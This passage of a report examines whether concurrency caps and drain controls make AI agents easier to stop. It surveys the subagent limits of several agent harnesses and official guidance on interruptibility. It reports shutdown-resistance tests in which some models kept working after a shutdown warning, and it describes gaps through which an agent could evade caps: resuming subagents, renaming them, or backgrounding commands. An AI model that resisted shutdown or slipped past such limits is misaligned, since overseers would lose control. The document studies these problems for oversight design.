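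An agent often can't know its longest chain in advance, because it reads each result before deciding what to do next. But researchers can measure the chain afterwards. For agents that research a question by sending out subagents, *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) adds the main agent's steps to those of the longest branch among the subagents working at the same time. If the main agent takes four steps and three subagents take three, five and twelve, the chain has sixteen steps, and splitting up the two shorter branches wouldn't shorten it.

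The paper warns that this measure counts steps and ignores how long each one takes. The calculated speedup can also mislead. A subagent that repeats another's work adds to the total number of steps without lengthening the chain, so the team appears more parallel even though it has achieved nothing more.

### Several tool calls at once

The closest thing to an experiment with different caps is *W&D* (Lin, Liew and colleagues, 2026), a study of web research by a single agent. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 100 questions from BrowseComp, a test that requires finding obscure facts online. In each turn, the model thought, requested tool calls and received the results. Before each turn, the researchers told it how many calls to make, and the harness ran them at the same time.

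With one call per turn, the agent answered 66% of 100 questions correctly, took an average of 1,522.6 seconds per question and cost $102.50 in total. With three calls per turn, it answered 68% correctly, took 904.2 seconds per question and cost $65.70, which is 41% less time and 36% less money. More calls per turn helped only when the agent had few turns.

| Calls per turn | Correct, limit of 10 turns | Correct, limit of 100 turns | Average turns used, limit of 100 |
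|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 66% | 45.7 |
| 2 | 45% | 68% | 27.1 |
| 3 | 48% | 68% | 23.8 |
| 5 | 53% | 60% | 19.9 |
| 8 | 56% | 63% | 15.2 |

With only 100 questions, the differences in the third column could be chance, but the drop in the number of turns is much clearer. At three calls per turn, the agent made about 70 calls instead of 46 but stopped to reason only half as often, which made it cheaper and faster.

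Some models benefited less. With three calls per turn, DeepSeek-V3.2 used a third fewer turns and was about as accurate as before. A Qwen model got 11% of the questions right instead of 8%, but its average number of turns rose from 18.5 to 52.1.

The experiment probably overstates how much a cap would slow an agent. Lin and colleagues changed how many calls the model requested, whereas a cap would change how many the harness runs at the same time. If the model requests three searches and the harness runs them one after another, the model still takes only one turn to request all three. The agent waits longer because the searches no longer overlap, but it keeps the saving in turns and most of the saving in money.

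A capped agent would also keep any accuracy it gains from making several calls. In one case, a tool failed to read a PDF of university tuition fees, and the model that summarized the page made up an answer. An agent that made one call accepted the answer, while one that made several got contradictory answers, detected a problem and searched again. This check also works if the calls run one after another.

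Lin and colleagues also tried changing the number of calls per turn during the task. Starting with three, then dropping to two after 25 turns and one after 50, gave results 6% better than a constant three. Starting with one and rising to three gave the worst results. If this holds for other work, a cap that tightens towards the end of a task may harm results less than one that is tight from the beginning.

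### Teams that research

Larger savings come from using several agents. In the system described in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a lead agent starts three to five subagents at once, and each subagent makes three or more tool calls at once. These two changes cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. A 90% cut is a tenfold speedup, which by Little's law requires about ten calls in progress at once. Three to five subagents making three calls each have nine to fifteen in progress. The 90% figure is the best case, and the article gives no average.

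The team, with Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, also scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

Anthropic's multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many tokens as a chat, while a single agent used about four times as many. Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp. Some of the multi-agent systems' advantage therefore probably came from doing more work, and a capped agent with the same token budget might find the same answers later.

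The lead agent waits for a whole batch of subagents to finish before it continues. If four take three minutes and the fifth takes ten, four slots stay empty for seven minutes. But no subagent is running between batches, so the operator has a regular point at which to stop the system. Anthropic regarded the waiting as a bottleneck and expected that letting agents start new subagents at any time would eventually be worth the added complexity. That change would make the system faster but remove the regular stopping point.

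### Which tasks gain and which lose

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams of up to four on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The teams were arranged in four ways, which differed in whether a lead agent directed the others and whether the others could talk to each other. Each team had about the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each member had less. The results measure success rather than time, and are given as changes relative to the single agent's score.

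| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Change with a team, worst to best arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office work with many tools | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software faults | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. They did well in finance because one agent could study company filings while another read the news and a third worked out the effect on operations. Crafting in Minecraft, by contrast, is a chain of steps that must be done in order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone on the grid and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although only the crafting job was necessary. In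 terms of Graham's bound, the chain was nearly as long as the whole job, so extra agents added messages without saving any time.

Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to worsen performance once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. They put the overhead of teamwork at 58% to 515%, depending on the arrangement, but describe this figure in some places as extra tokens and in others as extra turns or messages. Models have improved greatly since 2025, so if the 45% threshold still holds, single agents now exceed it on many more tasks, and a cap on subagents would do less harm than it would have then. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that developers often use teams where a single agent would perform better.

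Software development falls in between. Agents can write parts of a program separately, but the parts have to fit together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of 10 to 80 agents that spent twelve hours building a text-based fantasy game. As the groups grew, a smaller share of the agents' proposed code changes made it into the game. The share fell most steeply for two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Groups of 80 agents opened 876 proposals with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6 but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them.

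Unmerged changes are an example of work that an agent can start faster than it can finish. A limit on open proposals might have raised the number completed, although nobody tested this. The newer models managed better, but all the games were bad. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by hardly touching one another's files, and only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its changes.

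Searching for security flaws is much easier to divide, because an agent that misses a flaw in one file doesn't spoil another agent's search elsewhere. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects while sharing a forum. With Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Separate agents assigned to particular sections found 21 using 6.5 million, but when Anthropic counted only flaws in those sections, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. A cap would slow either method roughly in proportion to the slots it removed.

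The number of agents also affects cost. In the application development tests in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but total use kept rising as the group grew. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes spending $20,000 on nearly 2,000 sessions in which 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler.

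### A thousand agents on one proof

In September 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a researcher and dozens of agents had written in 11 days. Martin and colleagues then had 1,000 agents, the largest team in these studies, prove the theorem again in 28.7 hours. The second team was about nine times as fast, used a third as many output tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

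Parallel work doesn't explain all of this. The second team used a newer model and started with 47 lemmas (intermediate results) already proved in the first project and a list of 60 statements to prove. It also worked without the researcher and the specialized platform that had guided the first team, which would tend to slow it down. Because of these differences, we can't tell from the two runs how much longer the second would have taken with a cap of 100 or 10.

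They show that a task with long chains of reasoning can still keep a very large team busy, if someone divides it well. The agents claimed tasks in a shared database, and a lead agent assigned work to the other 999. The first project had struggled early on because its agents lost track of its state, until its developers gave them a shared record of which statements were ready to prove.

### Parallel work that saves no time

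If developers reward a model for working in parallel, it may start more subagents than the task needs. *Kimi K2.5*, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the subject of such training. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), its reward had three parts:

reward = task result + λ₁ × (speedup over working in sequence) + λ₂ × (subagents that finished).

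The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrank to zero during training, so by the end only the task result counted. Otherwise the model could have earned points by starting pointless subagents. The last term rewarded the model when all the subagents it had started ended. This discouraged abandoned work, but a model could earn the full reward while always keeping some subagent busy. According to the survey, Moonshot has published too little about the training for others to reproduce it.

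*SwarmBench* (2026) tested how well models direct groups of subagents. Kimi K2.5 ran the most work in parallel, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly less. *SwarmBench* attributes the time saved mainly to how the lead agent organizes the work, such as whether it avoids repetition and needless waiting. A cap might therefore reduce an agent's parallel work without slowing it down, but only if the agent first gives up the parts that save no time.

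### Much of the fastest work needs no cap

The largest measured time savings from running operations in parallel come from reading and searching. Stopping a web search midway wastes a few cents and leaves nothing half-done, so a search falls outside the definition of an in-flight operation and a cap needn't count it. Anthropic's research system could still run its fifteen simultaneous searches under a cap of one if the harness could distinguish searches from actions that change something.

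Much of the work on Fermat's Last Theorem could also have been interrupted safely. Each agent wrote its proofs in a separate sandbox (an isolated computer environment) and on its own branch, a private copy of the project's files, so an operator could have discarded an unfinished proof without damaging the shared version. Stopping an agent could have left shared work half-done only while the agent was merging into the shared version or updating the shared database. Capping how many of those steps could run at once would have slowed the project far less than capping the number of agents.

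The database agent can't exempt as much of its work from the cap, because its job is to move customers and notify them. It could still exempt running tests and copying blocks into a staging area. We can therefore infer little from the measurements above about how a cap that counts only operations with lasting effects would affect performance. To estimate this, someone would have to vary K on tasks such as migrations, deployments and payments, and record time, errors and how many operations a sudden halt leaves half-done.

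### Whether fewer agents behave more safely

Less parallel work might also improve safety in a way unrelated to stopping. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine on the same tasks. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for software that caught at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

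No agent could both catch 95% of sepsis cases and meet the cost goal, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money. In the test group, 28 of 100 patients had sepsis, and treatment cost $4,000, compared with $500 for a discharge. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, for an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient.

| Model | Sepsis cases caught, team compared with single agent |
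|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 percentage points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point lower |

On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and single agents, at 3 points. The other models' teams scored 12 to 17 points lower than their single agents. A model's result on one task therefore predicted its result on the other poorly.

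Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than an agent working alone to test the finished software on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it when they did notice. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. This is a correlation, since the experimenters didn't control which teams tested their software. On the news task, the same behaviors accounted for 16%, which could be due to chance.

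This comparison doesn't test a concurrency cap, because the single agent saw the whole problem and was responsible for all of it, whereas each programmer in the team had one module. If a harness had let only one agent run at a time, the same eight programmers would have worked in turn with the same narrow assignments. They might have done a little better, because the last ones could have tested nearly finished software, but each could still have assumed that patient safety was someone else's job. A single agent can also start hundreds of overlapping operations and remain responsible for all of them.

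The most successful remedies also didn't change the team's size. When the manager made one of the eight programmers responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's code, Mythos Preview's team caught more sepsis cases than an ordinary single agent. Results were less consistent for other models, but adding a written safety specification made the remedy more reliable. Clear responsibility seems to matter more here than how many agents run at once.

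A direct test would keep the roles and instructions fixed and let one, two, four or eight programmers run at a time. The harness that Srinivasan and colleagues released would be a reasonable place to start, since it can run agents concurrently or in rounds. Until someone runs such a test, the safety gap is a reason to be careful about dividing work among agents, but only weak evidence for a cap.

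### Paying all the time or only when stopping

A permanent cap slows an agent even if nobody orders a stop, while closing admissions doesn't affect its speed until someone uses it. The difference is large for the agent with 60-second operations. The table's figures are based on that agent starting operations at regular intervals and the harness closing admissions at a random moment.

| Cap | Throughput | Average drain time | Longest drain time | Half-done after a sudden halt |
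|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100% | 57.5 s | 60 s | 12 |
| 6 | 50% | 55 s | 60 s | 6 |
| 1 | 8% | 30 s | 60 s | 1 |

Cutting the cap from twelve to six halves the agent's output. It also shortens the average drain by two and a half seconds and halves the number of operations that a sudden halt leaves incomplete. Whether having fewer incomplete operations is worth losing half the output depends on how much harm each one does and how often sudden halts occur. It almost certainly isn't worth it for reversible operations, but it might be for bank transfers.

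If the operator wants regular moments with no operations in progress, scheduled drains slow the agent much less than a cap of one. With one drain an hour, the agent with 60-second operations has to wait 60 seconds instead of five between two starts, so it loses 11 of its 720 starts, or about 1.5% of its output. For the database agent, an hourly drain would stretch the copying from about 20 hours to a little over 21, compared with more than 33 under a cap of one. Time spent on backups or inspections would be extra.

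Regular drains would also show whether closing admissions works. An operator who closes admissions only in an emergency might discover only then that the harness missed a subagent or a background process. A permanent cap would still limit the damage if the order to close admissions never arrived. The operator can get some of that protection without losing speed by setting the cap just above what the agent normally needs. Early versions of Anthropic's research system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. A cap of twelve would have prevented that without slowing a team of five.

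Some companies already let running agents finish their tasks while sending new work elsewhere. Anthropic does this when it updates its research system, gradually directing new requests to the new version while the old one keeps running, so users lose no service. An operator who has to stop an agent completely loses the work it would have done before it was allowed to start new operations again, but that loss is small if operations are short. If a stop order turned out to be a false alarm, the agent with 60-second operations would have lost about a minute, so its operator could reasonably stop it on fairly slight suspicion.

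## What the limits in deployed agents count, and what official guidance asks for

An operator who wants to cap an agent, or stop it on slight suspicion, depends on the controls in its harness. Several widely used harnesses now limit how many subagents can run at once. Their makers introduced or changed some of these limits during 2026, so a default from May might be out of date by December.

### Most limits count subagents

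Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allows up to 20 concurrent subagents and three layers of delegation by default. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, as it stood in November 2026, the limit of 20 applies to all layers combined across the whole session. Claude Code does not limit the total number of subagents over a session.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had a lower limit in May 2026. OpenAI's *Subagents* gives default limits of six open threads (one per agent conversation) and one layer of subagents. Codex starts subagents only when the user asks for them. Users can ask Codex to close the threads of finished agents, which suggests that idle agents may count towards the six.

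OpenClaw is an open-source program for running personal agents. In September 2026, its *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* listed limits of eight running subagents for the whole program, five active children per agent session, and five layers of subagents. Five children per session across five layers would allow a tree of 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 subagents, but only eight could run at once and the rest would have to wait.

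GitHub's Agentic Workflows run AI agents automatically in response to events in a software project, such as a bug report. As of May 2026, GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* allowed one agent job at a time for each AI engine, the service that supplies the agent.

| Harness | What it counts | Scope of the count | What escapes the limit | Time limit | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (November 2026) | Running subagents: 20 | Whole session | Background commands, resumed subagents, copies of the conversation that a user starts, one whole mode | No default; optional limit on turns | The harness returns an error |
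| Codex (May 2026) | Open agent threads: 6 | Whole session, apparently | Anything that isn't an agent thread | 30 minutes, for batch workers only | Not documented |
| OpenClaw (September 2026) | Running subagents: 8; active children: 5 | 8 for the whole program; 5 for each agent session | Runs older than about two hours, in the count of children | Optional | Subagents beyond eight wait in a queue |
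| GitHub (May 2026) | Agent jobs: 1 | Each AI engine | Jobs that carry out the agent's requested changes | 20 minutes for the agent; 6 hours for other jobs | Later jobs wait |

These limits would not have caught the database agent's overlapping jobs. At 10:08 the agent was running two copy jobs and a test but no subagents, so Claude Code would have counted zero against its limit of 20. GitHub would have counted one job, however many blocks that job was copying.

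### Work that runs outside the count

Claude Code checks its limit when the agent uses the tool that starts a subagent. The agent can also resume a finished subagent by sending it a message. The resumed subagent takes a slot, but the harness doesn't check whether one is free. An agent with 20 running subagents and 10 finished ones could therefore end up with 30 running.

The limit also depends on the type of agent. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, as of October 2026, describes an experimental feature in which several full sessions work as a team. Anthropic recommends starting with three to five teammates but sets no hard limit. When this feature is on, a subagent generally becomes a teammate if Claude gives it a name, which Claude can do without asking. Claude can therefore move a subagent from a category with a limit of 20 to one with no hard limit by naming it.

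Large scripted runs, which Anthropic calls workflows, have separate limits. In June 2026, the technology company Inventive HQ reported these limits as 16 agents at once (fewer on a small computer) and 1,000 in total per run.

Each session also has its own count, so an agent with command-line access could probably get 20 more slots by starting another Claude Code session as an ordinary command.

Background commands are a larger gap, because they are often the operations that a sudden halt would leave half-done. A Claude Code subagent can start a command, move it to the background and end its turn while the command keeps running. In early November 2026, Anthropic made three changes that send more work to the background:

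- When a message reaches a running background agent, the harness moves that agent's current command to the background without stopping it (3 November).
- The harness moves a background subagent's shell command to the background after three minutes (4 November).
- When an outside tool server runs a request as a long task, the harness moves it to the background at once (6 November).

Suppose a background subagent starts a ten-minute copy job at 10:00. At 10:03 the harness moves the job to the background, and the subagent can end its turn. Its slot is then presumably free, although the job has seven minutes left. Anthropic made the harness move jobs after three minutes to save money, because a long command could outlast the temporary copy of the conversation that makes the next request cheaper.

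With the change of 3 November, if the main agent passed the manager's order to a subagent in the middle of a copy job, the subagent would receive the order sooner. But its arrival would also move the copy job to the background, where it would keep running.

OpenClaw can drop a long-running subagent from its count while that subagent is still running. It stops counting a run as active if no end has been recorded after two hours, or after the run's own time limit plus a short grace period, whichever is longer. The run also disappears from the list of active subagents and no longer holds up a parent that is waiting for its descendants to finish. This prevents a crashed subagent from occupying a slot forever. But a healthy subagent three hours into a migration could be dropped too, and a manager who checked the list would not see it.

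### What happens when the slots are full

When Claude Code refuses to start a subagent, the error message includes an instruction not to retry. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.217* (2026), the agent then does the work itself or asks the user to raise the limit. The harness withholds the tool for starting subagents from nearly all subagents at the bottom layer, so they also do the work themselves.

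This largely avoids slot deadlock, since a parent that can't start a child can do the child's work in its own slot. But it also means the limit restricts delegation rather than work, so the main agent can be at its limit of 20 subagents and still start another copy job.

OpenClaw has an unusual extra limit on results it has failed to deliver. It warns the operator when 25 finished subagents have results waiting and blocks new subagents at 50, until someone resends or dismisses enough of those results. This caps one kind of pending dependency, but it counts only subagents that have finished, so it doesn't show whether any work is still half-done.

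### Why the makers set these limits

The makers mainly cite cost, load and predictability as reasons for their limits. OpenAI warns that deeper nesting can turn a broad instruction into repeated rounds of delegation, which use more tokens, take longer and put more load on the user's computer. OpenClaw describes its limit of eight as a "safety valve" because all the subagents share the resources of one program.

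By default, GitHub lets a workflow assign work to only one other agent, to prevent exponential growth in which one workflow starts three agents and each of those starts three more. GitHub notes that growth is then linear. Each agent could still hand over to another indefinitely unless another limit ended the chain.

Anthropic gave a similar reason in June 2026, when it first let subagents start subagents of their own. It capped the chains at five layers "to prevent runaway concurrent trees". A release on 21 July added the limit on concurrent subagents and, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026), turned nesting off by default. By November the default was three layers, so an operator who relied on it would have had three different depth limits in about five months.

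Preventing runaway growth makes agents easier to stop, because there are fewer of them to find. But none of the four makers presents its concurrency limit as a way to reach a clean stop. Claude Code's main exemption suggests that Anthropic didn't design its limit for that purpose. The harness doesn't enforce the limit in ultracode, a mode in which Claude plans a workflow for every substantial task. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* explains that a user who turns on this mode has already opted in to large runs. That is a good reason to drop a limit on spending, but it would be a poor reason to drop one that kept the agent stoppable, since large runs are the hardest to stop.

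### Whether any of them guarantees a quiescent moment

To guarantee a moment after a stop order when nothing is running, a harness has to block new operations and limit how long each running operation can last, including everything that operation starts. The limits on concurrent agents do neither by themselves, but some of these harnesses have other controls that help.

Claude Code's limit on concurrent subagents accepts only positive whole numbers, so an operator can't set it to zero to stop new subagents from starting. The operator could instead deny the agent the tool that starts subagents, but the agent could still run commands itself and could probably still resume finished subagents by messaging them.

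A more useful setting turns off background work. Claude can still run several subagents at once, but it waits for all of them to finish before taking its next step, and no command can move to the background. This gives the operator regular points when nothing is running, except for timers, programs that detach themselves and work on other machines, without limiting Claude to one operation at a time. The operator might still wait any length of time for such a point, because subagents have no default time limit. The optional limit on turns doesn't solve this, since a turn can take any amount of time and Claude can resume a subagent that reaches the limit.

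Claude Code also lets users set a spending limit for a run. When spending reaches the limit, the harness refuses new subagents and stops those running in the background without letting them finish. Classmethod lists this as a fix in the July release. Before then, background subagents kept running after the limit was reached.

It is harder to get a team of agents to a point where nothing is running. When teammates finish a task, they can take the next available one from a shared list, so two or more can be working at once until the list runs out. To shut down a teammate, the lead agent sends it a request, which the teammate can accept or reject with an explanation. If it accepts, it finishes the request or tool call it is already running before it exits, much like a drain. The drawback is that this shutdown depends on the teammate accepting. A user can also stop a teammate directly with a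 keystroke.

Claude can send a message to resume an ordinary subagent that it stopped itself. If the user stopped the subagent, the harness blocks Claude's messages to it until the user resumes it.

Codex's clearest bound on how long work can continue is in an experimental batch feature, which reads a table and starts one worker for each row. Each worker has 30 minutes by default, and Codex waits for the whole batch before it exports the results. With 100 rows and six workers at a time, the batch would take at most 17 rounds, or eight and a half hours. No worker would be running after that, provided that the time limit also ends whatever the worker started. Codex also waits for all the results it requested from ordinary subagents, which creates a similar boundary but with no default time limit.

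**OpenClaw** has the most thorough stop command of the four harnesses. When a user sends "/stop" in the chat, OpenClaw stops the session's work, clears its queues and cancels the whole tree of active subagents. It reports how many subagents it stopped and how many it failed to stop. According to OpenClaw, some clean-up may continue after the request is acknowledged. The command cancels work instead of letting it finish, so it would leave the copy jobs half-done.

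Subagents keep running after their parent finishes or reaches its time limit, so an operator who waits for the work to end by itself has to allow for every layer. If each subagent may run for ten minutes and starts a child just before its time is up, five layers could last almost 50 minutes after the main agent starts its last subagent. The limit on layers therefore helps to limit this wait more than the limit of eight does, as long as the operator sets a time limit on each subagent.

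Killing the program is less reliable than using the stop command. After a restart, OpenClaw automatically resumes recently interrupted subagents, even if someone killed the program before it could record a shutdown. This is useful after a crash, but an operator who cut the power because the agents were doing harm could find them working again after turning the machine back on.

GitHub Agentic Workflows come closest to meeting the conditions. An agent job is limited to 20 minutes by default, and the agent has read-only access to the project. It submits proposed changes as requests, which separate jobs check and carry out. An operator can therefore usually stop the agent without leaving the project half-changed, as with the database agent that copies blocks into a staging area.

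GitHub also has a "stop-after" setting, which prevents new agent jobs from starting after a chosen time. If an operator sets it to 48 hours, the last agent job ends within 48 hours and 20 minutes. A separate job that carries out the agent's requests could then take up to six hours by default. This is the only one of these controls that blocks new jobs while letting running ones finish, but the operator has to choose the time in advance. It also wouldn't cover work that the agent had already assigned to another agent elsewhere.

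The one-job limit contributes less to this guarantee than the time limits do. A team that uses two AI engines can have two agent jobs running at once, and two are enough to keep overlapping until the stop-after time.

### Caps in the Australian report

Official guidance focuses more on stop controls than on caps. Of the guidance discussed here, only the report that Reid and colleagues of the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026 lists a cap on concurrent subagents among the controls for a failed stop. In that report, caps and time limits are the fallback in case a shutdown signal doesn't reach the subagents. The caps would also cover how often agents call outside services and how many resources they use.

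They recommend no particular number, and the report doesn't require a cap. It offers controls for organisations to choose from and makes no policy recommendations.

Like the overlapping copy jobs, abandoned subagents could stay within both a cap and a time limit and still go on forever, if each started a replacement as its time ran out. To prevent this, the platform also has to refuse new subagents once the supervisor has stopped. Reid and colleagues separately advise checking authority before every privileged action. That check would block new subagents if the platform treated starting one as privileged and withdrew the supervisor's authority when the supervisor stopped.

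The report also proposes a limit based on how much work people can review. An organisation would set a maximum load for each reviewer and track measures such as how long requests have been waiting for approval. If the load got too high, the system would have to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. This is closer to a cap designed for human control than any of the product limits. But it limits decisions waiting for a person rather than operations in progress, so an agent whose work needs no approval could run any number of copy jobs.

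### Interruptibility as a principle

An international scientific meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing agents, including interruptibility. People should be able to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent should not be able to tamper with the controls for doing this. Developers should build these controls outside the model's reasoning and offer a range of responses, from slowing an agent down to pausing, isolating and terminating it. Whoever controls the environment where an agent runs is responsible for reversing the effects of the agent's actions when necessary.

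The principle doesn't require a concurrency cap or set a maximum drain time. "At any point" is stricter than a guarantee that the agent will at some moment have nothing in progress. An agent that can stop cleanly only between copy jobs doesn't meet it, but one whose jobs can all be aborted might. Adjustable caps would still be a practical way to provide the milder responses. An operator could lower the cap from 20 to five to slow the agent down, or to zero to pause new work.

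Limits on concurrent agents appear under a separate principle, multi-agent stability, which covers faults that spread from one agent to another. Its example is an Anthropic service that limits the number of agents in a session and the layers of delegation. These limits are again meant to contain growth, not to bring the agents to a stop.

National guidance also focuses on the switch itself. China's national committee for cybersecurity standards calls for "one-click control" of highly autonomous systems. In a case study of OpenClaw, Singapore's media and technology regulator recommends running kill switches on a separate control system that the agent can't tamper with. A cap needs the same separation, because otherwise the agent could change its own limit.

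### Shutdown with a record of the work

*Safe AI Evaluation*, an article by Qinghua Lu of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, contains the most detailed procedure for stopping work that an agent has started. The article covers tests of AI systems rather than everyday use, and it is a design proposal, so nobody is required to follow it.

Under Lu's proposal for coordinated shutdown, the test environment records all the work that each agent starts, delegates or schedules, and the permissions for that work. When a stopping condition is met, a controller outside the agents' reach uses the records to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and withdraw access. It also disables saved instructions or changed settings that could restart the work. An independent verifier then checks for remaining processes, tasks and permissions. If the stop is urgent, this check comes afterwards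 so that it doesn't delay the shutdown. Before the system restarts, people have to check its configuration and any saved state it will reuse.

The proposal has no cap, but its records would solve much of the counting problem. A harness that could list every task an agent had started, directly or through others, could also refuse the next one when the list reached K. Lu points out that incomplete records make it harder to stop only the affected work, so a shutdown may also interrupt unrelated tasks. A cap based on the same records would allow too many operations if some entries were missing.

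Coordinated shutdown cancels work instead of letting it finish. That is reasonable in a test environment, where operators can often discard a half-finished task. For the company's database, the controller would also need to decide which copy jobs to finish and which to roll back.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets rules for human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Perez quotes paragraph 4(e), which says people must be able to interrupt such a system with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". An agent that only moves customer records probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but one that decides on credit or hiring could be.

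The requirement matches what the manager wanted at 10:08, and it leaves the same questions open. Perez notes that such rules rarely specify who may stop a system, when they may stop it or what counts as a safe state. The quoted wording also gives no deadline. A cap alone probably would not meet the requirement, but a harness that stops accepting new operations and ends every running one within a known time would seem to, whatever its cap.

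Article 14 is unusual in being binding. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may resume. A regulator who wanted to make "a safe state" testable could ask providers to state their longest drain time and demonstrate it under full load.

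## How agents have behaved when limited or told to stop

No published experiment appears to have varied a concurrency cap and measured whether, or how fast, people could then stop the agent. Researchers could run the database agent with caps of one, two, six and twenty, order it to stop at random moments, and then prevent new operations from starting in only half of the runs. They would measure how long the work took to end and how many blocks it left split. The available evidence is indirect and comes from studies of other limits, tests in which models received stop orders, and incident reports.

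### Experiments on other limits

*QwenGyre* (2026), a framework for training agents on very long tasks, includes the record of one agent that was limited to two concurrent subagents. The agent tried to start four at once, received two error messages, and started the remaining work in later calls. One subagent's work broke off partway. The main agent then found that software packages were missing, although its own tests had passed, and launched another attempt. The cap delayed some of the work, but the main agent was still delegating when its record ended. This was a single run, and nobody was trying to stop the agent.

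Heavy load can make a drain longer. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) replayed recorded model replies while running the agents' tool calls for real, and raised the rate of incoming requests from 0.5 to 6 per second. The average time per request rose about tenfold on one set of questions that agents answered by looking up documents, and about thirteenfold on another. Other tasks slowed down much less. If operations slow each other down this much, a lower cap shortens the drain by making each operation faster, which it can't do when load doesn't affect how long operations take.

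An experiment on caps would also have to control what the agent knows. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a collection of long engineering tasks, varied only the time limit stated to Claude Opus 5.5. When told it had four hours, the model stopped sooner, often after about an hour on an aircraft-design task. No run reached its limit, so the difference came from the stated limit alone. An agent that knows about a cap might likewise plan differently, such as by putting more work into each operation.

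### Models told that they are about to be shut down

The best-known test of shutdown resistance comes from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risky behavior in AI systems. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of math problems, and the models had to request each new problem with a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

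Clearer instructions reduced noncompliance more in some models than in others. Telling the models to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the instruction added that it should comply even if this interrupted the task, and to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models arrive at their behavior, ran a similar test with a stricter measure. The team counted a model as complying only if its next action was the request that would shut it down. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports the team's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 1,000 runs in each condition.

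| Condition | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown message may come, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| As above, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but the shutdown message comes after the task is finished | 100% |

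o3 and OpenAI's o4-mini also complied in every run under the last three conditions. The team concluded that the models had received conflicting orders and didn't know which came first. When Gemini failed to comply despite an advance warning, its written reasoning said that it had to finish the task or at least avoid losing its progress. The team didn't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, but argued that this test can't detect one.

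A commenter on the team's post objected that this explanation doesn't address the worry. The commenter argued that if a model works out that shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, it is reasoning exactly as theorists predicted, even if a clear instruction still outweighs that reasoning. Developers also can't write such an instruction for every harmful shortcut a model might discover, the commenter said. The reply was that the models showed only a reason to finish one particular task, not a general wish to survive.

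On both readings, the model carried on because its work was unfinished, so this dispute is less important for the manager of the database agent. The last row of the table shows that models stop readily once they have finished. A cap doesn't put the agent in that position, because even between two copy jobs, when nothing is half-done, it may still have 150 blocks to move.

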